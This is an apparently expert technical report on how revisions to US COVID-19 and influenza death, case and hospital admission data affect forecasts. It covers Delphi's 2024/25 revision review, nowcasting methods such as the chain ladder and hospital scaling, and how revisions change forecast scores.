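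The spike from Ohio's overlooked deaths was present in the data version of 15 February 2021, but by 22 February JHU CSSE had redistributed it over earlier dates. A team that waited a week would have seen higher death counts on those dates and no sudden jump.

When JHU CSSE did not know the true dates of a batch of backlogged deaths, it left them on the date they were reported. Cramer and colleagues therefore scored forecasts against a series in which only some backlogs had been moved to the right weeks. A forecaster could correctly predict how many people died in a given week and still get a poor score, because the official count also included deaths from months before.

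Other compilers did not always make the same corrections. The Cleveland Fed (2021), a regional branch of the US central bank, used the Johns Hopkins series together with the COVID Tracking Project's death counts by race. Only the Johns Hopkins series included the adjustment for Ohio, so the bank had to adjust the counts by race itself. It multiplied each daily increase from November to 14 February by a constant, chosen so that the adjusted total matched the revised total. For example, if a state had reported 2,000 deaths over that period and then found 500 more, each day's count would rise by 25%. This assumes that the missing deaths were spread over time in the same way as the reported ones. If staff overlooked a larger share of deaths in the busiest weeks, which seems likely, the adjusted peak would still be too low.

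The bank also found a temporary error in West Virginia's count of cumulative deaths among Black residents, which fell on 3 and 6 January 2021 and recovered on 10 January. Subtracting successive totals to calculate new deaths would produce negative values followed by a false surge. The bank replaced the two low values with an average from the surrounding days.

A separate Johns Hopkins research group automated this kind of repair with software described in Johns Hopkins Infectious Disease Dynamics' *covid_deaths_and_data*. The software looks for outliers, removes the excess and spreads it over a chosen earlier period. This preserves the total, but the user has to guess the period unless they know where the reports came from. The software could also misclassify a real surge as a late batch, especially in a small county, where one nursing home outbreak can multiply weekly deaths.

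The Environmental Protection Agency's dashboard team was more cautious. It reviewed outliers every week and flagged those that might affect the trend, but rarely changed the values. This avoids inventing data, but a model that takes in the series automatically will still treat a flagged spike as real unless it also uses the flags.

### Death revisions in counties, early 2020

Altieri and colleagues counted how often county death figures changed after their first publication. They used data up to 21 June 2020 from USAFacts, which, like Johns Hopkins, compiled reports from state and local agencies. They found 2,100 revisions, almost half of them made the day after the original entry. Only 582, about 27%, changed the figure by more than two deaths. Of these, 354 were increases, or 61% (the paper gives 67%). Increases were much more common among the largest revisions, accounting for 57 of the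 61 that exceeded 200 deaths. The four biggest decreases were all in Washington State, which had admitted errors in its death reports.

The figure of 2,100 overstates the number of separate corrections because the data were cumulative. If a county discovers on 20 May that it missed a death on 10 May, it must raise the total for every day from 10 to 19 May, which produces ten revisions for one death. Only 2.1% of counties, or about 65, had any revisions, and they averaged more than 30 each. The 57 large increases may therefore reflect only a few events, so they are weak evidence of how often large corrections occurred. They are consistent with the pattern in Ohio and New Jersey, where the big changes came from deaths that officials had missed or not yet included.

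A lack of revisions does not prove that a county's figures were right. Altieri and colleagues also compared USAFacts with the New York Times, which drew on similar agencies. On any given day, the two sources' death counts differed by more than five in fewer than 1% of counties, but by more than 100 in a few. Different collection times and rules may explain the gaps, but neither organisation published its rules in full.

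For their own forecasts, most revisions made little difference. After a large upward revision, however, the predictions could become unstable for several days.

### Cases as an input to admissions forecasts

These faults can affect an admissions forecast even if the admissions data are perfect. People often test positive before they go into hospital, so a rise in cases can give early warning of a rise in admissions. For the same reason, 24 of the 28 models in the mortality evaluation used case data to forecast deaths. Lopez and colleagues point out that the relatively successful forecasts of US deaths and French hospitalisations generally used local case reports. This only suggests that case data improve forecasts, since deaths and admissions come later than cases and may be easier to predict for that reason alone.

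A backlog of cases falsely signals a rise in admissions. A model that assumes 5% of newly reported cases lead to an admission one week later would predict 650 extra admissions if all 13,000 tests in Ohio's December 2020 backlog were positive. But those patients had been tested up to five weeks earlier, and most of those who needed hospital care would already have been admitted. A holiday gap has the opposite effect, because the model predicts a fall in admissions when only case reporting has slowed.

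Changes of definition affect the data for longer than spikes do. If a state starts to include probable cases and its weekly count rises by 20%, the number of admissions per reported case falls by about 17%, although the disease is no milder. A model fitted to earlier data will overpredict admissions until its estimate of this ratio adjusts. Uncorrected spikes in the fitting data may also cause the model to underestimate how strongly cases predict admissions, because no matching rise in admissions follows them.

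Even smooth series can produce misleading model results if their delays differ. Ma, Van Mieghem and Kitsak (2023), in *Reporting delays*, studied the first wave in eight regions outside the United States. In Spain, newly reported deaths peaked on 1 April 2020, but the number of people recorded as infectious did not peak until 23 April. Taken at face value, these dates put the peak in deaths three weeks before the peak in infections. Ma and colleagues estimated the delays and removed them, which reduced the error of a simple epidemic model by up to 50%. Their method assumes that death and recovery rates stayed constant throughout the wave. The result does not show how much the correction would improve a US admissions forecast.

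JHU CSSE stopped collecting data on 10 March 2023, more than a year before CDC's new Forecast Hub opened, so teams in that Hub cannot use JHU case counts as a current signal. Teams that train models on case counts from 2020 to 2023 will still encounter the old backlogs and changes of definition.

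## How large the revisions to hospital admissions are

Delphi has used its dated copies of the federal admissions data to measure how often and by how much the published counts change. In the daily series that ended in April 2024, 80% of values never changed after they were first published, compared with 16% in the weekly series during the 2024/25 season. Much of this gap comes from differences in what Delphi counted.

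### Three sets of measurements

The 80% figure applies to dates from 1 November 2020 onwards in the older HHS series, according to Delphi. Most changes came one or two weeks after the first value, and a few came after ten weeks or more.

A weekly total is more likely to change than a daily value because a revision to any of its seven days can alter it. If each day had an independent 20% chance of revision, about 79% of weekly totals would change (1 − 0.8⁷), close to the 84% that changed in 2024/25. But a hospital that reports late probably misses several days at once, so the revised days cluster in fewer weeks. Between 20% and 79% of weekly totals built from the old daily series would therefore change.

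For the current weekly series, Delphi's documentation compares the highest and lowest values published for each reference week. The median difference is 2% and the mean is 5.4%. A few very large revisions, for example from 10 to 100, pull the mean above the median.

According to the same documentation, 20% of recent values were revisions. This can be consistent with a season in which 84% of counts changed, because each weekly release repeats the counts for earlier weeks. If Delphi included every value from the preceding two months, each reference week would appear in about nine releases, and about two of those appearances would be revisions. This fits Delphi's remark that values that change usually do so once or twice.

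Delphi's forecasting team made the most detailed measurements in May 2025, when it reviewed the counts for weeks ending between 23 November 2024 and 10 May 2025. The data cover 1,336 state-weeks from 54 places, including the country as a whole. Of these state-weeks, 211 (16%) never changed and 1,012 (76%), including those 211, changed no more than three times.

The review measures the size of revisions by relative spread, which is the difference between the highest and lowest published values divided by the highest. If a count goes from 410 to 452 and then to 460, the relative spread is 50/460, or 0.11. A count that doubles has a relative spread of 0.5. Among the 1,125 state-weeks that changed, 615 (55%) had a relative spread below 0.1. Including the unchanged ones, 62% of all state-weeks were below 0.1.

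One first value appeared 25 days after the end of its week, instead of the usual four. At least half of the first values were within 20% of the latest version. Values took an average of 8.1 days to come that close, and the slowest took 174 days, exactly the time from 23 November to 16 May, the date of the last version in the review. At least one count from the first week of the study therefore stayed more than 20% away from its latest value until that version.

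The review probably understates how often counts change, because there was little time for the most recent counts to be revised. CDC first published the count for the week ending 10 May only two days before the last version.

Different denominators cannot fully explain why the review reports larger revisions than Delphi's documentation. The review lists the 20 places with the largest average spreads. Even if the other 34 had no revisions, the mean over all 54 would be about 7%, compared with 5.4% in the documentation. One likely reason for the remaining difference is that the review starts from CDC's preliminary Wednesday release, whereas the documentation may start from the fuller Friday one. The documentation also gives one set of figures for a dataset that includes influenza and RSV, and it does not state the period analysed.

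For the Forecast Hub, the review is the better guide because teams must submit on Wednesday evening.

### Steady shortfalls and sudden corrections

Revisions do less harm if forecasters can anticipate them. Delphi's *season summary 2025* describes under-reporting as fairly consistent within each place, with some unusual revisions that changed a whole curve for a couple of weeks.

The steady shortfalls come from incomplete first releases. In the influenza data, early values were especially likely to be too low for New Mexico, New Hampshire, Oklahoma and Alaska. If a state's first value is usually about 80% of its eventual count, a forecaster can adjust for the difference. Delphi judged by eye that it could have estimated most places' shortfalls beforehand, for both COVID-19 and influenza. *Back2Future* (2021), an earlier study of other COVID-19 data, identified five typical patterns among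 more than 30,000 sequences of revisions.

Two versions of Arizona's influenza data halved the counts for every week in the state's history, and a later version restored them all at once. Because the error affected every week equally, a chart of the faulty data would have shown no sudden drop. A forecaster could have noticed the problem only by comparing the faulty version with an older one or with another source. Arizona's COVID-19 counts were also badly wrong for a couple of weeks.

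Such an error also distorts the statistics, because halving a count gives it a relative spread of at least 0.5 even if its first and latest values are identical. A similar error in the COVID-19 data, made when CDC had published half of the season's weeks, would alone have contributed about 0.25 to Arizona's average spread, which was 0.28. Arizona's high average therefore does not show that its Wednesday values were usually very incomplete.

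**Minnesota** had a similar fault in one version of its COVID-19 data, where the whole curve was wrong. Delphi thought this might be the same version that affected Arizona. If so, the error probably arose at CDC or a shared supplier, since two states are unlikely to make such an error independently in the same week. In the influenza data, only one week in Minnesota was badly wrong. The state's average spread was just 0.11 for both diseases, so an average can hide a serious error that lasts for one version.

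New Hampshire's early values were usually too low, but one early COVID-19 value was much too high, and its influenza count for the week ending 29 March 2025 was later revised from 124 to 34. Delphi attributes the over-reporting in New Hampshire, Minnesota and Idaho to bad estimates or data entry errors. A forecaster who had learned to raise New Hampshire's early counts would have added to the error in those that were already too high.

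In the District of Columbia, the COVID-19 admissions curve changed erratically from one version of the data to the next, but the numbers were tiny. For the week ending 15 February 2025, revisions raised the count from 8 to 13, an increase of more than 60%.

Upward revisions can be sudden too. Delphi's forecasters sometimes replaced a suspicious early value by hand, and later recorded, as a ratio, how far the original was from the latest value. The approximate counts below come from these ratios.

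| Place and week ending | Disease | Early value | Latest value | Share missing at first |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Georgia, 15 February 2025 | COVID-19 | 150 | 260 | 42% |
| Georgia, 15 February 2025 | Influenza | 410 | 730 | 44% |
| New Jersey, 22 March 2025 | COVID-19 | 40 | 310 | 87% |
| New Jersey, 22 March 2025 | Influenza | 35 | 345 | 90% |

Neither state was among the 20 places with the largest average spread for COVID-19, so a forecaster would not have expected gaps of this size from their usual shortfalls. In each state, the early counts for COVID-19 and influenza were missing almost the same share of admissions. This suggests that hospitals were missing or a transmission failed, because an error in a single COVID-19 field would not have affected the influenza count. The forecasters had picked out these weeks because the early values looked wrong, so the weeks are not typical.

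Downward revisions are less common than upward ones, but *A Retrospective Evaluation of Backfill Estimation Models for Influenza, COVID-19, and RSV* compared first and final values over 26 weeks and found them in 21 of 52 jurisdictions, often early in the season. Hospitals had just started using new forms under a new mandate, which may have led to more mistakes in those weeks.

### Where the revisions were largest

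The table shows the ten places with the largest average relative spread for COVID-19 admissions in Delphi's review, with the influenza figures for comparison.

| Place | COVID-19 | Influenza |
|---|---:|---:|
| Puerto Rico | 0.348 | 0.357 |
| Arizona | 0.281 | 0.259 |
| District of Columbia | 0.265 | 0.198 |
| Missouri | 0.253 | 0.197 |
| Arkansas | 0.233 | 0.212 |
| New Mexico | 0.226 | 0.215 |
| Washington | 0.224 | 0.279 |
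| Oklahoma | 0.216 | 0.261 |
| Idaho | 0.197 | 0.206 |
| Montana | 0.193 | 0.178 |

Kansas, New Hampshire, Rhode Island, Kentucky and Hawaii have the next largest revisions for COVID-19. *Forecasting Season 2024/25 Summary*, a presentation by two of Delphi's forecasters (Shemetov and Weber, 2025), singles out the District of Columbia, Arizona, Minnesota, Missouri and Hawaii for "massive" COVID-19 revisions. The lists differ because a single large revision stands out on a chart but has a limited effect on a season's average.

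Small counts partly explain the ranking. Alaska recorded six COVID-19 admissions in the week ending 4 January 2025, so a single admission reported late would change the total by 17%. In a state with 600 admissions, 100 would have to be reported late to have the same effect. Small states also have fewer hospitals, so a hospital that misses the deadline is likely to account for a larger share of the state's total.

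But size cannot be the main reason for every place on the list. Alaska is not among the top 20 for COVID-19, although its weekly count in early 2025 was often ten or fewer. Washington, Arizona and Missouri rank in the top seven, although each has more than six million residents. Their large spreads must come from how hospitals report or how intermediaries and agencies process the reports.

The number of revisions does not reliably indicate their size. According to Delphi's documentation, Texas had about seven times as many revisions as California but the smallest median difference between highest and lowest values of any state, at 0.08%. Idaho, New Hampshire, Hawaii and North Dakota had some of the highest median differences, and all of them except North Dakota also appear in the review's top 20 for COVID-19.

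An average of percentage revisions gives every place equal weight, which can mislead anyone interested in the number of patients. Revisions raised the District of Columbia's count for the week ending 15 February by roughly the same percentage as Georgia's, but they added about 110 admissions in Georgia and five in the District.

### Influenza admissions

Hospitals report influenza admissions to NHSN on the same form as COVID-19 admissions, so many reporting faults should affect both. The 2024/25 figures for the two diseases are almost identical. For influenza, 17% of state-weeks never changed, and 55% of those that did had a relative spread below 0.1. The ten places with the largest average spread are also the same, except that New Hampshire replaces Montana for influenza.

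Delphi's team thought the COVID-19 data looked more heavily revised on the charts, but acknowledged that its own statistics did not support this. The COVID-19 counts were smaller, which may have made the same number of late admissions look like a larger revision.

*Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* describes the reporting of influenza admissions as "remarkably stable", particularly in the first season. It examined forecasts from CDC's influenza challenge, which used daily HHS reports summed by week. In 2021/22, 94% of updates changed a state's or territory's weekly count by fewer than ten admissions, compared with 83% in 2022/23. Updates often came within two weeks of first publication.

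That description depends on the size of the counts. When there are 1,000 admissions nationally, a level that influenza exceeded in most weeks of both seasons, the 52 jurisdictions average only 19 each, so a revision of nine would be almost half of the average jurisdiction's count. At the December 2022 peak of 26,600, the average was about 510, and the same revision would be less than 2%. The fall from 94% to 83% may therefore be due only to there being more patients in the second season, not to hospitals becoming less reliable.

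The two percentages also describe only the updates, not how many counts never changed, so they are consistent with Delphi's finding that four-fifths of daily values stayed the same but cannot confirm it. *Flusion* (2024), a paper on an influenza forecasting model, likewise found that most revisions to NHSN influenza admissions were small. It used the same threshold of ten admissions to exclude forecasts from a sensitivity check.

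None of these figures measures changes in how many hospitals report. Influenza reporting became mandatory on 2 February 2022, and recorded admissions rose partly as a result. Like the effects of the changes in COVID-19 reporting rules, such a rise does not necessarily appear as a revision.

### Emergency department visits

CDC also publishes the percentage of emergency department visits that end in a COVID-19 diagnosis, using data from its National Syndromic Surveillance Program (NSSP). The program received data from 78% of US emergency departments in May 2024, according to Delphi's *National Syndromic Surveillance Program Emergency Department Visits*. Delphi's notes on the admissions data include the same percentage for the same month, so the 78% in those notes may be a copying error and may not describe hospital admissions reporting.

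The next table compares the revisions to these percentages with the revisions to admissions in the 2024/25 review.

| | COVID-19 admissions | Influenza admissions | COVID-19 share of emergency visits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| State-weeks | 1,336 | 1,336 | 1,250 |
| Never changed | 16% | 17% | 13% |
| Changed at most three times | 76% | 72% | 88% |
| Relative spread below 0.1, among those that changed | 55% | 55% | 81% |
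| Longest time to come within 20% of the latest value | 174 days | 174 days | 25 days |

The emergency department figures changed slightly more often, but usually by much less, probably because they are percentages. If hospitals with a tenth of a state's patients report late, the admissions count falls by about a tenth, but the share of emergency visits due to COVID-19 hardly changes unless the late hospitals have an unusually high or low share.

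Revisions to the emergency department data come less from late reports than from new departments joining the programme. When a department joins, CDC adds its past visits, which changes the historical percentages for its state and for the country. Delphi has seen changes to values about two years old. Such changes affect the data forecasters use to train their models, though they may matter little for next week's forecast.

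During the season, Delphi's team relied on the emergency department percentages to correct early admissions values. In its review, the team tested whether the percentages available on the forecast date were a better guide to the final admissions count than the early count was, by calculating each one's correlation with the final count in each state. A correlation near 1 means that two measures rise and fall together, even if one is a percentage and the other a number of patients.

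For influenza, the emergency department percentage had the higher correlation everywhere except Louisiana. For COVID-19, its correlation was somewhat higher in most places and clearly higher in Nevada, the District of Columbia, Maryland and Montana. The early admissions count had a slightly higher correlation in Alabama, Massachusetts and South Dakota. Neither measure worked well in Hawaii, where the correlation was about 0.25 for the emergency department percentage and negative for the early admissions count.

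Delphi's published code seems to favour the emergency department data. It labels each early admissions value with its publication date, then matches it to the final count for the week ending on that date. CDC takes at least four days to publish a week's count, so the early value must belong to an earlier week than the final count, whereas the emergency department percentage belongs to the same week. Part of the percentage's advantage may therefore come from more recent information rather than smaller revisions. The mismatch could also help explain Hawaii's negative correlation, which would be surprising if the early and final values counted the same patients.

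Shemetov and Weber report that emergency department data improved Delphi's forecasting model more than either Google searches for symptoms or wastewater measurements did. The model also used the early admissions count, so this does not show that emergency department data predict the final count better than the early count does. The data also cannot help in Missouri, which had the fourth-largest average spread for COVID-19 admissions but, according to Delphi's documentation, sent no emergency department data to the programme.

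## Estimating the missing admissions before forecasting

On a Wednesday evening, a Forecast Hub team has a first count for the latest week, and that count will probably rise. The team can use it, drop it and forecast from the week before, or estimate the final count. The choice affects the forecast because many models start from the last value. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, show that the CDC ensemble's forecasts were badly wrong in the 2024/25 cases where the last count later changed most.

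### The reporting triangle

Most nowcasting methods start from a reporting triangle, a table in which each row is a reference week and each column is a delay. The triangle below covers COVID-19 admissions in California as of the week ending 28 June 2025. Its figures come from *getting started*, CDC's guide to its nowcasting software. The one-week column gives the first published count. The next columns give the admissions that each later release added or removed. Changes after the fourth week never exceeded four admissions, so the table omits them.

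| Week ending | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks | Total so far |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 19 April | 500 | +24 | +1 | 0 | 525 |
| 26 April | 494 | +32 | +2 | 0 | 528 |
| 3 May | 479 | +7 | −3 | 0 | 483 |
| 10 May | 449 | +33 | +1 | +11 | 494 |
| 17 May | 359 | +109 | +8 | −3 | 473 |
| 24 May | 535 | +36 | +12 | 0 | 583 |
| 31 May | 680 | −96 | −3 | +7 | 588 |
| 7 June | 528 | +47 | +15 | – | 590 |
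| 14 June | 482 | +36 | – | – | 518 |
| 21 June | 505 | – | – | – | 505 |

The empty cells at the bottom right stand for changes that had not happened yet, and a nowcast fills them in. The simplest estimator divides the early count by the share that has usually arrived by that delay:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{C_d}{F_d}$$

Here *C* is the count published *d* weeks after the reference week, and *F* is the share of the four-week total usually published by then. In the seven weeks with complete rows, the first releases contained 3,496 admissions and the four-week totals 3,674, so *F* after one week is 95.2%. The nowcast for the week ending 21 June is 505 / 0.952, or about 530 admissions.

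This calculation leaves out the weeks ending 7 and 14 June, whose rows are only partly filled. The chain ladder, which actuaries developed for insurance claims, includes them by working one delay at a time. In the nine weeks with at least two releases, the second release raised the combined count from 4,506 to 4,734, a factor of 1.051. The factors for the third and fourth releases are 1.008 and 1.004. Multiplying 505 by all three gives about 537.

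CDC's software uses a general version of the chain ladder that Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2025) present in *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*. Like the simple estimator, this version assumes that the delay pattern stays constant over time.

### When the delay pattern shifts

The California data contain two weeks in which that assumption failed. When CDC first published 359 admissions for the week ending 17 May, the previous four weeks suggested a usual share of 95%, so the simple estimator would have given 377. The count later rose to 473, which means the estimator would have recovered only 18 of the 114 missing admissions. A forecaster would still have seen a steep decline from the week before, although the later data show a fall of just 4%.

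Two weeks later, the first count was too high rather than too low. It was 680 for the week ending 31 May, and CDC later lowered it to 588. The simple estimator would have raised it to about 740, increasing the error from 92 admissions to about 155. The slow week of 17 May added to the error by pulling the usual share down to 92%. Without that week, the share would have been 94% and the nowcast about 720.

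Dividing by a share below 100% raises the count, so it cannot predict a downward revision. In an extreme case reported in *Flusion*, Washington State's influenza count for the week ending 7 October 2023 fell from 43 to 4. Upward and downward revisions can also have separate causes. In New Zealand, health officials added some COVID-19 admissions late and reclassified others as unrelated to the virus, according to *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026). Using a single share combines these two processes and may not predict either one well.

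The analyst must also decide how many weeks to wait before treating a count as final. CDC uses seven weeks in its California example, where the nowcast for the week ending 1 February 2025 is 968 admissions, with no uncertainty. By the time of the nowcast, the published count had reached 986, evidently because of changes after the seventh week.

German data were a harder test because they dated COVID-19 hospitalisations by when the health authority registered the case, which could be well before admission. Same-day figures contained only 50–60% of the final number. Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany*, collected daily nowcasts from eight models between November 2021 and April 2022. The models removed a large part of the bias. Most estimates were still slightly too low because the teams underestimated very long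 delays, and almost all the models' intervals were too narrow. The best model overall used case counts as well as hospital data and allowed for longer delays than the others. For the most recent days, the average of all the models did best.

Johnson and colleagues later used the German data to test how much delay history a nowcast needs and whether that history can come from a broader population. Doubling the training period reduced the WIS by 6%, while halving it raised the WIS by 8%. Applying the national delay pattern to each age group raised the WIS by 14% overall and more than doubled it for children under five, whose reports arrived faster than average. US states also differ in how complete their first counts are, so a national share is likely to fit some of them poorly. But Hub teams could not have estimated state shares reliably in November 2024, because CDC had only just begun its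 Wednesday releases.

### Scaling by the hospitals that have reported

A team with no record of past reporting delays can instead divide the admissions count by the share of hospitals that have reported, for example by 0.8 if 80% have reported.

*A Retrospective Evaluation of Backfill Estimation Models for Influenza, COVID-19, and RSV* tested this idea against three alternatives, using 26 weeks of NHSN data from 52 jurisdictions. Each method estimated how much the latest count would still rise, and the study compared the resulting estimate with the final value.

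| Method | Estimated backfill | Result compared with no correction |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Zero | – |
| Scaling by hospitals | Proportional to the share of hospitals yet to report | Worse in most cases for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV |
| Compromise used during the season | Between zero and the scaled estimate | Better in most places for influenza and COVID-19, but not for RSV |
| Regression fitted after the season | Based on the whole season's data | Better in most places for influenza and COVID-19, but not for RSV |

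Scaling by hospitals consistently overestimated the backfill. The likely reason given in the study is that hospitals serve populations of different sizes, so the share of hospitals missing can differ greatly from the share of patients missing.

Suppose a state has 40 larger hospitals with nine COVID-19 admissions each and ten smaller ones with four each, for a true total of 400. If the ten smaller hospitals are late, the early count is 360. Dividing by 0.8, the share of hospitals that have reported, gives 450, which is 50 too high, while the uncorrected count is only 40 too low. Averaging the two gives 405. If ten of the larger hospitals are late instead, the early count is 310 and scaling gives 388, which is much closer to the true total. The share reporting is 80% in both cases, so a forecaster cannot tell from it which hospitals are missing.

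The consistent overestimates suggest that hospitals that report late usually have fewer admissions than average. This fits what hospital associations told GAO about small and rural hospitals. Hospitals that never report may also contribute to the overestimates. Scaling adds an estimate of their admissions, but the final data never include them, so the scaled figure could be closer to the true number of admissions but further from the number that evaluators use.

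The regression gave the most accurate estimates, but it needed the complete season's data, so a forecaster could not have used it during the season. Its accuracy shows roughly how well such a correction could do with hindsight. The compromise needed only current data, and the study recommends it for influenza and COVID-19.

The methods assume that backfill cannot be negative, so downward revisions in 21 jurisdictions reduced their accuracy. The failure for RSV is harder to explain. One possibility is that many RSV patients are infants who go to a few children's hospitals, which would make the number of missing hospitals an even worse indicator of the number of missing patients.

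### Corrections by hand

In 2024/25, Delphi's forecasters replaced only the counts that looked wrong. In May 2025, Delphi compared the replacements with the latest published values. The table shows all eight COVID-19 replacements, with approximate counts calculated from the errors Delphi lists.

| Place and week ending | Published at the time | Replacement | Latest value | Effect on error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
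| Georgia, 15 February | 152 | 210 | 262 | Smaller |
| New Jersey, 22 March | 41 | 270 | 311 | Smaller |
| Kentucky, 22 March | 116 | 130 | 135 | Smaller |
| Arkansas, 22 March | 31 | 85 | 61 | Smaller |
| District of Columbia, 15 February | 8 | 18 | 13 | Same |
| Alaska, 22 March | 7 | 15 | 10 | Larger |
| South Dakota, 1 March | 16 | 35 | 20 | Larger |
| New Hampshire, 11 January | 80 | 150 | 86 | Larger |

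Half of the replacements were closer to the latest value than the published count had been. Delphi calls this "basically guessing", which seems too harsh. The forecasters correctly predicted that all eight counts would rise, although they raised five of them too far. The errors in the published counts total 447 admissions, compared with 211 for the replacements. Nearly all of the improvement came from Georgia and New Jersey, where much of the data was missing. In New Hampshire, the published count was only six admissions too low, and the replacement was 64 too high.

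The influenza replacements did worse. Only eight of 23 (35%) reduced the error, and five changed counts that CDC had not revised by May. The combined error rose from about 1,570 admissions to 2,020.

Most of the added error came from one reference week. For the week ending 1 February 2025, the forecasters lowered the influenza counts of seven states, apparently because they looked too high. Only Arizona's adjusted count was closer to the latest value than the original had been. In California, they replaced about 4,300 admissions with 3,900, and the reported count later rose to 4,400. Across the other weeks, the replacements reduced the combined error by about a fifth.

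The forecasters correctly suspected that New Hampshire's influenza count of 124 for the week ending 29 March was too high, but they lowered it only to 100, and the latest value was 34. Manual review can therefore help when a count is plainly implausible, but it is much less reliable for setting the new value. Delphi concluded that it should model each place's usual revisions and add alerts for apparent reporting errors.

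### Learned corrections

*Back2Future*, from 2021, describes a neural network that learned revision patterns in the data and used them to correct other models' forecasts of COVID-19 deaths. Besides deaths, it used 20 other weekly series for each of the 50 states, including hospital admissions, test results, mobility and symptom surveys.

The network first linked series whose past revisions had followed similar paths, even if they came from different states or measured different things. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one value at a time, then learned to predict how each series would change next. Another recurrent network processed a forecasting model's past predictions together with the early and revised death counts for the same weeks. The final part combined this information into a correction between −1 and 1. A correction of 0.1 would raise a forecast of 200 deaths to 220.

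The researchers retrained the network for every week from June to December 2020, using only the data versions available at the time. They applied it to five leading forecasts from the original Hub and measured the errors against data from February 2021. The mean absolute error fell by 6.65% on average. For the Hub's ensemble, it fell by 5.2% two weeks ahead and by 3.6% three and four weeks ahead. The GT-DC model improved most, by about 10–13%.

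To check whether the network had only learned each model's habitual errors, such as a tendency to forecast too few deaths, the researchers trained a simpler network on past predictions without the revision histories of the other series. The simpler network made all five models worse, which suggests that the revision histories were important.

These gains are now mainly of historical interest. The network depended on data sources from 2020, several of which have ended, and it corrected single-number forecasts without estimating uncertainty. The first published death counts also differed from the final ones by only about 5% on average. The result therefore does not show how much a similar network would improve the WIS of an admissions forecast today.

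A more recent method lets the usual share vary with circumstances. *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* (2025) estimates both how many events occur and the probability that each report arrives after a given delay. The algorithm fills in the unreported events using its current estimates, re-estimates both quantities from the completed data, and repeats. The fitting step can use neural networks or XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, so the analyst need not specify how delays depend on the place or time of year.

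For hospital admissions, such a model might capture late holiday reports or differences in delay between states. It would need enough past revisions for training, and a new data system provides few. It would also need a separate component for admissions that CDC later removes, because a probability of late reporting cannot be negative.

### Carrying the uncertainty into the forecast

Even a good nowcast leaves some doubt about the last count, and the forecast should include that doubt. Suppose a model carries the last count forward, and its forecast for the next week would have a standard deviation of 40 admissions if that count were certain. If the nowcast has a standard deviation of 30 and the two errors are independent, the combined standard deviation is

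$$\sqrt{40^2 + 30^2} = 50$$

The 95% interval should then extend about 98 admissions on each side of the median instead of 78. A team that treats the nowcast as an exact count will submit intervals that are too narrow, even if the nowcast is right on average.

The effect can be larger for a model that extends the latest trend. If the last count is 10% too low and the one before it is correct, the model starts too low and underestimates growth. If it multiplies the last count by the latest weekly growth factor for each week ahead, its forecast is 19% too low one week ahead and 27% too low two weeks ahead.

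Johnson and colleagues estimate a nowcast's uncertainty by rerunning the method as of earlier dates and comparing the results with the reports that arrived later. They then fit a probability distribution to the errors at each delay. On the German data, their 50% intervals contained 55% of outcomes and their 95% intervals contained 96%, so the intervals were slightly too wide, if anything.

The choice of distribution determines whether a nowcast allows for downward revisions. By default, CDC's software models the admissions still to come with a negative binomial distribution, which can't go below zero. CDC's *state nowcasts*, a guide to running the software for many states, offers two alternatives that can. A normal distribution rounded to whole numbers suits large counts that are rarely revised downward. The Skellam distribution, which describes the difference between two random counts, suits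 small counts that are often revised downward. For California's week ending 31 May, either alternative could have extended the interval below the first count of 680, but the centre would still have been too high.

The forecasting model then has to use the whole range of possible counts. One way is to draw many plausible values for the last count, make a forecast from each and pool the results:

$$p(\text{future}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p\left(\text{future} \mid \text{older counts},\, x^{(k)}\right)$$

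where *x* is the *k*-th plausible value of the last count and *K* is the number of draws. The pooled forecast is wider whenever the individual forecasts disagree. If the draws include a small chance of a major reporting failure, it also gets a longer tail.

CDC's *Getting Started with NowcastAutoGP* demonstrates this with national COVID-19 admissions. CDC multiplied each latest count by 100 random factors, centred on 1.105 and mostly between 1.05 and 1.17, then made 20 forecasts from each result and pooled them. The pooled forecasts did best on a score closely related to the WIS, and forecasts from the unadjusted count did worst. Forecasts that dropped the last week ranked between the two, with wide intervals because the model had to forecast a week further ahead.

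The demonstration scored forecasts from only seven dates. CDC also applied the same distribution of factors to every date, and it seems to have estimated that distribution partly from revisions made after the earlier forecasts. A team working in real time would have known less about the usual shortfall, so the comparison probably overstates the benefit of nowcasting.

The range of factors is also too narrow for individual states, because errors in different states partly cancel out in the national total. In California, the first count was 24% below the latest value for the week ending 17 May and 16% above it for the week ending 31 May. A state forecast needs a wider range that includes factors below 1.

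## How a revision changes a forecast's score

A revision can change a forecast's score in four ways. The model may start from a wrong last value, or the evaluator may score the forecast against a wrong outcome. The baseline model may start from a wrong value, which shifts the relative score of every other model. An ensemble that weights its members by past performance may also give too much weight to the wrong members, because their earlier forecasts were scored against incomplete outcomes.

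### A wrong last value

Suppose a simple rule sets its median at the last reported count, with a 50% interval of ±10% and a 95% interval of ±25%. A state has 100 admissions in the last week before the forecast and 100 again in the target week. The first report for the last week is either correct or, because some hospitals report late, only 80. The table shows the forecast's WIS in each case, calculated with the two intervals.

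| | First report 100 | First report 80 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Median | 100 | 80 |
| 50% interval | 90–110 | 72–88 |
| 95% interval | 75–125 | 60–100 |
| Median term | 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 0.5 × 20 = 10 |
| 50% interval term | 0.25 × 20 = 5 | 0.25 × (16 + 4 × 12) = 16 |
| 95% interval term | 0.025 × 50 = 1.25 | 0.025 × 40 = 1 |
| WIS (sum divided by 2.5) | 2.5 | 10.8 |

Suppose that 5 state-weeks in 100 have the faulty first report and the other 95 score 2.5. A team using the rule in real time has a mean WIS of 2.915. An analyst who runs the same rule on final data a year later has a mean of 2.5 and appears 14% better.

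Five in 100 is not an extreme assumption. Bracher and Funk found that the last available count later changed by more than 25% in 18% of state-weeks in 2024/25, though many of those counts were small.

The score rises faster than the shortfall in the first report. With a first report of 50, the rule scores 44.25, so one such state-week in 100 raises the mean score about as much as five with a first report of 80. The direction of the error matters less than its size. If the first report is 120 and CDC later lowers it to 100, the score is 10.2.

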